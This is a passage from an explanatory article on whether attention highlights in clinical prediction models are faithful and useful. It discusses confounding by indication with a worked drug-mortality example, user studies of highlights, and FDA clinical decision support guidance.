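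This limitation may be tolerable for coding. If a system suggests a code for pneumonia and highlights "large left lower lobe pneumonia", a coder can confirm the code from that phrase, even if the network relied on something else. A doctor can't check a forecast this way. The word "pneumonia" may be correct and relevant, but a doctor can't tell from it whether the patient's risk of death is 10% or 40%. To trust the forecast because of the highlight, the doctor has to assume that the forecast depended on the highlighted word.

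Edin and colleagues warn that convincing but unfaithful highlights could also persuade medical coders to accept incorrect codes. A faithful highlight should look odd when the prediction is wrong, so a developer who chose explanation methods by how well they agree with experts would favour methods that hide mistakes.

### Predictors that are not causes

A highlighted event can be a sign of illness or a response to it, rather than a cause, even if the display has passed every test of faithfulness and so the prediction did depend on that event.

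The two drugs at the top of Gandin and colleagues' ranking were norepinephrine and phenylephrine, which doctors give when a patient's blood pressure is dangerously unstable. The researchers cite studies that link these drugs, especially at high doses, with higher mortality. But patients who receive them are already in serious danger, so one would expect more of them to die even if the drugs save lives.

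For example, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, doctors give a drug to most of the severely ill patients and to few of the others.

| Patients | With the drug | Deaths | Without the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 150 | 60 (40%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Less ill | 50 | 2 (4%) | 750 | 45 (6%) |
| All | 200 | 62 (31%) | 800 | 70 (9%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups. But a model that has the drug order and no good measure of severity will learn that treated patients die more than three times as often. It will predict a high risk for them, and a faithful highlight will mark the drug order as the reason for the prediction. Both the prediction and the highlight are correct, but a doctor who stopped the drug because of the highlight would raise the patient's risk of death.

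The model estimates the probability of death among patients whose records contain the drug, $P(\text{death} \mid \text{drug})$, which is 31%. A treatment decision depends on a different quantity, the probability of death if doctors gave the drug to everyone. If severity is the only reason that treated and untreated patients differ, one can calculate this by weighting the risk at each level of severity $s$ by its share of all patients:

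$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{do(drug)}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{death} \mid \text{drug}, s)$$

Here "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of just observing it. With the drug, the risk of death is $0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 11.2\%$. Without it, the risk is $0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.06 = 14.8\%$. Withdrawing the drug from all 1,000 patients would raise the expected number of deaths from 132 to 148. Clinicians can't calculate this from attention weights or attribution scores, because the calculation requires knowing why some patients received the drug and others didn't.

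Choi and colleagues confused these two quantities when they said a drop in RETAIN's predicted risk suggested that medication helps. They had added two heart drugs, an antiarrhythmic and an anticoagulant, to a patient's record, and the predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. The drugs made negative contributions, and the contributions of valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank.

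The drugs may well help, but this experiment can't show it. RETAIN was trained on the records of patients whose doctors had chosen to prescribe these drugs. Those patients may have had their heart problem found earlier, seen their doctors more regularly or been well enough to tolerate the treatment. Any of these could lead the model to associate the drug codes with lower risk, even if the drugs did nothing. The same reasoning could lead to dangerous advice about other drugs. If adding norepinephrine to a record raised a model's predicted risk of death, a doctor who reasoned this way would conclude that the patient was better off without it.

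To find out whether the drugs prevent heart failure, researchers would need a randomised trial, or at least a comparison that accounts for the reasons for each prescription.

Tests create a similar problem, because even a normal result can raise the predicted risk if a doctor ordered the test out of worry, as in the earlier lactate example. Gandin and colleagues probably reduced this effect by dropping variables that were missing in at least 25% of cases and filling the remaining gaps. But every event in Choi and colleagues' data is a diagnosis, a drug order or a procedure, so it is there only because a clinician reached a conclusion or made a decision. The hospital admissions that looked plausible in the Catalan study also record decisions by doctors who already thought the patient was seriously ill.

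Sometimes the illness causes the highlighted behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest that walking and influenza vaccination had large weights because people with diabetes were trying to look after their health. A reader who mistook these behaviours for causes might conclude that vaccination leads to diabetes.

Related codes can also stand in for one another, so a faithful display may highlight an anticoagulant but not the valve disease, even though the disease may be what matters medically. Grouping codes makes highlights less specific. Choi and colleagues reduced about 14,000 diagnosis codes to 283 groups, so each group covers about 50 codes on average. A highlight on "heart valve disease" doesn't show which valve is affected or how badly.

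### What people do with highlights

Few studies have tested how medical experts use attention displays. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a type for each article and gave the probability of that type, and the display highlighted words in the abstract according to their attention weights. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlights had been.

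Raters consistently scored the helpfulness of the probability above 4 on average, but scored the highlights mostly between 1.5 and 2.6. For systematic reviews, highlights that shaded the background of the words scored 2.58, while those that drew a bar under each word scored 1.75. The weights came from the same model in both formats, so a helpfulness rating partly measures graphic design and can't serve as a measure of faithfulness.

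The low ratings may not carry over to patient records. The model had an F1 of 0.97, and an expert can usually identify a study's type by reading a short abstract, so the highlights could add little. They might be more useful in a chart with thousands of entries. Carvallo and colleagues also asked about workload. The experts rated background shading lowest for mental demand, at 37 compared with 46 for plain text, but felt least frustrated and most successful with plain text. These differences are weak evidence because there were only five experts and their answers varied widely. The study focused on the experts' opinions of the highlights and did not establish whether highlights made their decisions more accurate.

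*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. The 457 US clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and gave the likely causes. Some cases came with a model's predictions, and half of the clinicians also saw explanations of those predictions. The explanations were coloured regions on chest X-rays, not attention weights over events in a record.

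Without model predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Accurate predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when explanations were shown. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. This last difference is within the statistical error, so the explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. Exposing such faults is one of the main reasons for showing explanations.

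Event highlights could work better than image highlights, because a doctor can interpret the word "anticoagulant" more easily than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But a model that relies on a shortcut may still highlight sensible diagnoses, which could make event highlights work worse. A trial with event highlights and deliberately faulty clinical models would help settle this.

### What the FDA asks software to show

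In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A law passed in 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance is not legally binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version issued on January 29, lists four criteria that software must meet to be excluded:

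1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

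Highlights are most relevant to the fourth criterion. According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, identify the medical information the software needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also give the professional relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown, so they can apply their own judgement.

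A highlight could supply some of the information about the patient, but it can't meet these recommendations by itself. It doesn't show how the developers validated the model, which patients they intended it for, or which important results are missing from the record. A description of the validation may be more useful to a doctor than the highlight, and it is closer to the evidence that Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on.

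An unfaithful highlight would also defeat the purpose of the fourth criterion. A doctor who checks a highlighted anticoagulant against the chart can confirm that the patient takes it, but if the prediction depended on something else, the doctor has not reviewed its basis. The National Law Review's list does not include a removal test or any other direct measure of faithfulness. Developers who want to present highlights as the basis for a recommendation should supply one anyway, because otherwise they can't know whether the highlights let doctors review that basis.

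Many of the models discussed here would probably count as devices even with perfect highlights. The guidance treats repeated measurements from monitoring equipment as a pattern, so a model that analyses hourly vital signs from bedside monitors may fail the first criterion. Time pressure can also disqualify a model from the exclusion. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth criterion because it believes a professional may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is time-critical. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical".

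One FDA example roughly shows which software the agency will regulate as a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain, provided it meets the other criteria. Software that uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours remains a device under FDA oversight. RETAIN's forecast of heart failure from past codes resembles the permitted example more than an hourly warning of death in intensive care does. According to Innolitics' transcript, however, well-understood and accepted sources should also support the relevance of the patient information. That is easy to show for blood pressure, but harder for a model that uses every code in the record, including the removal of a skin lesion.
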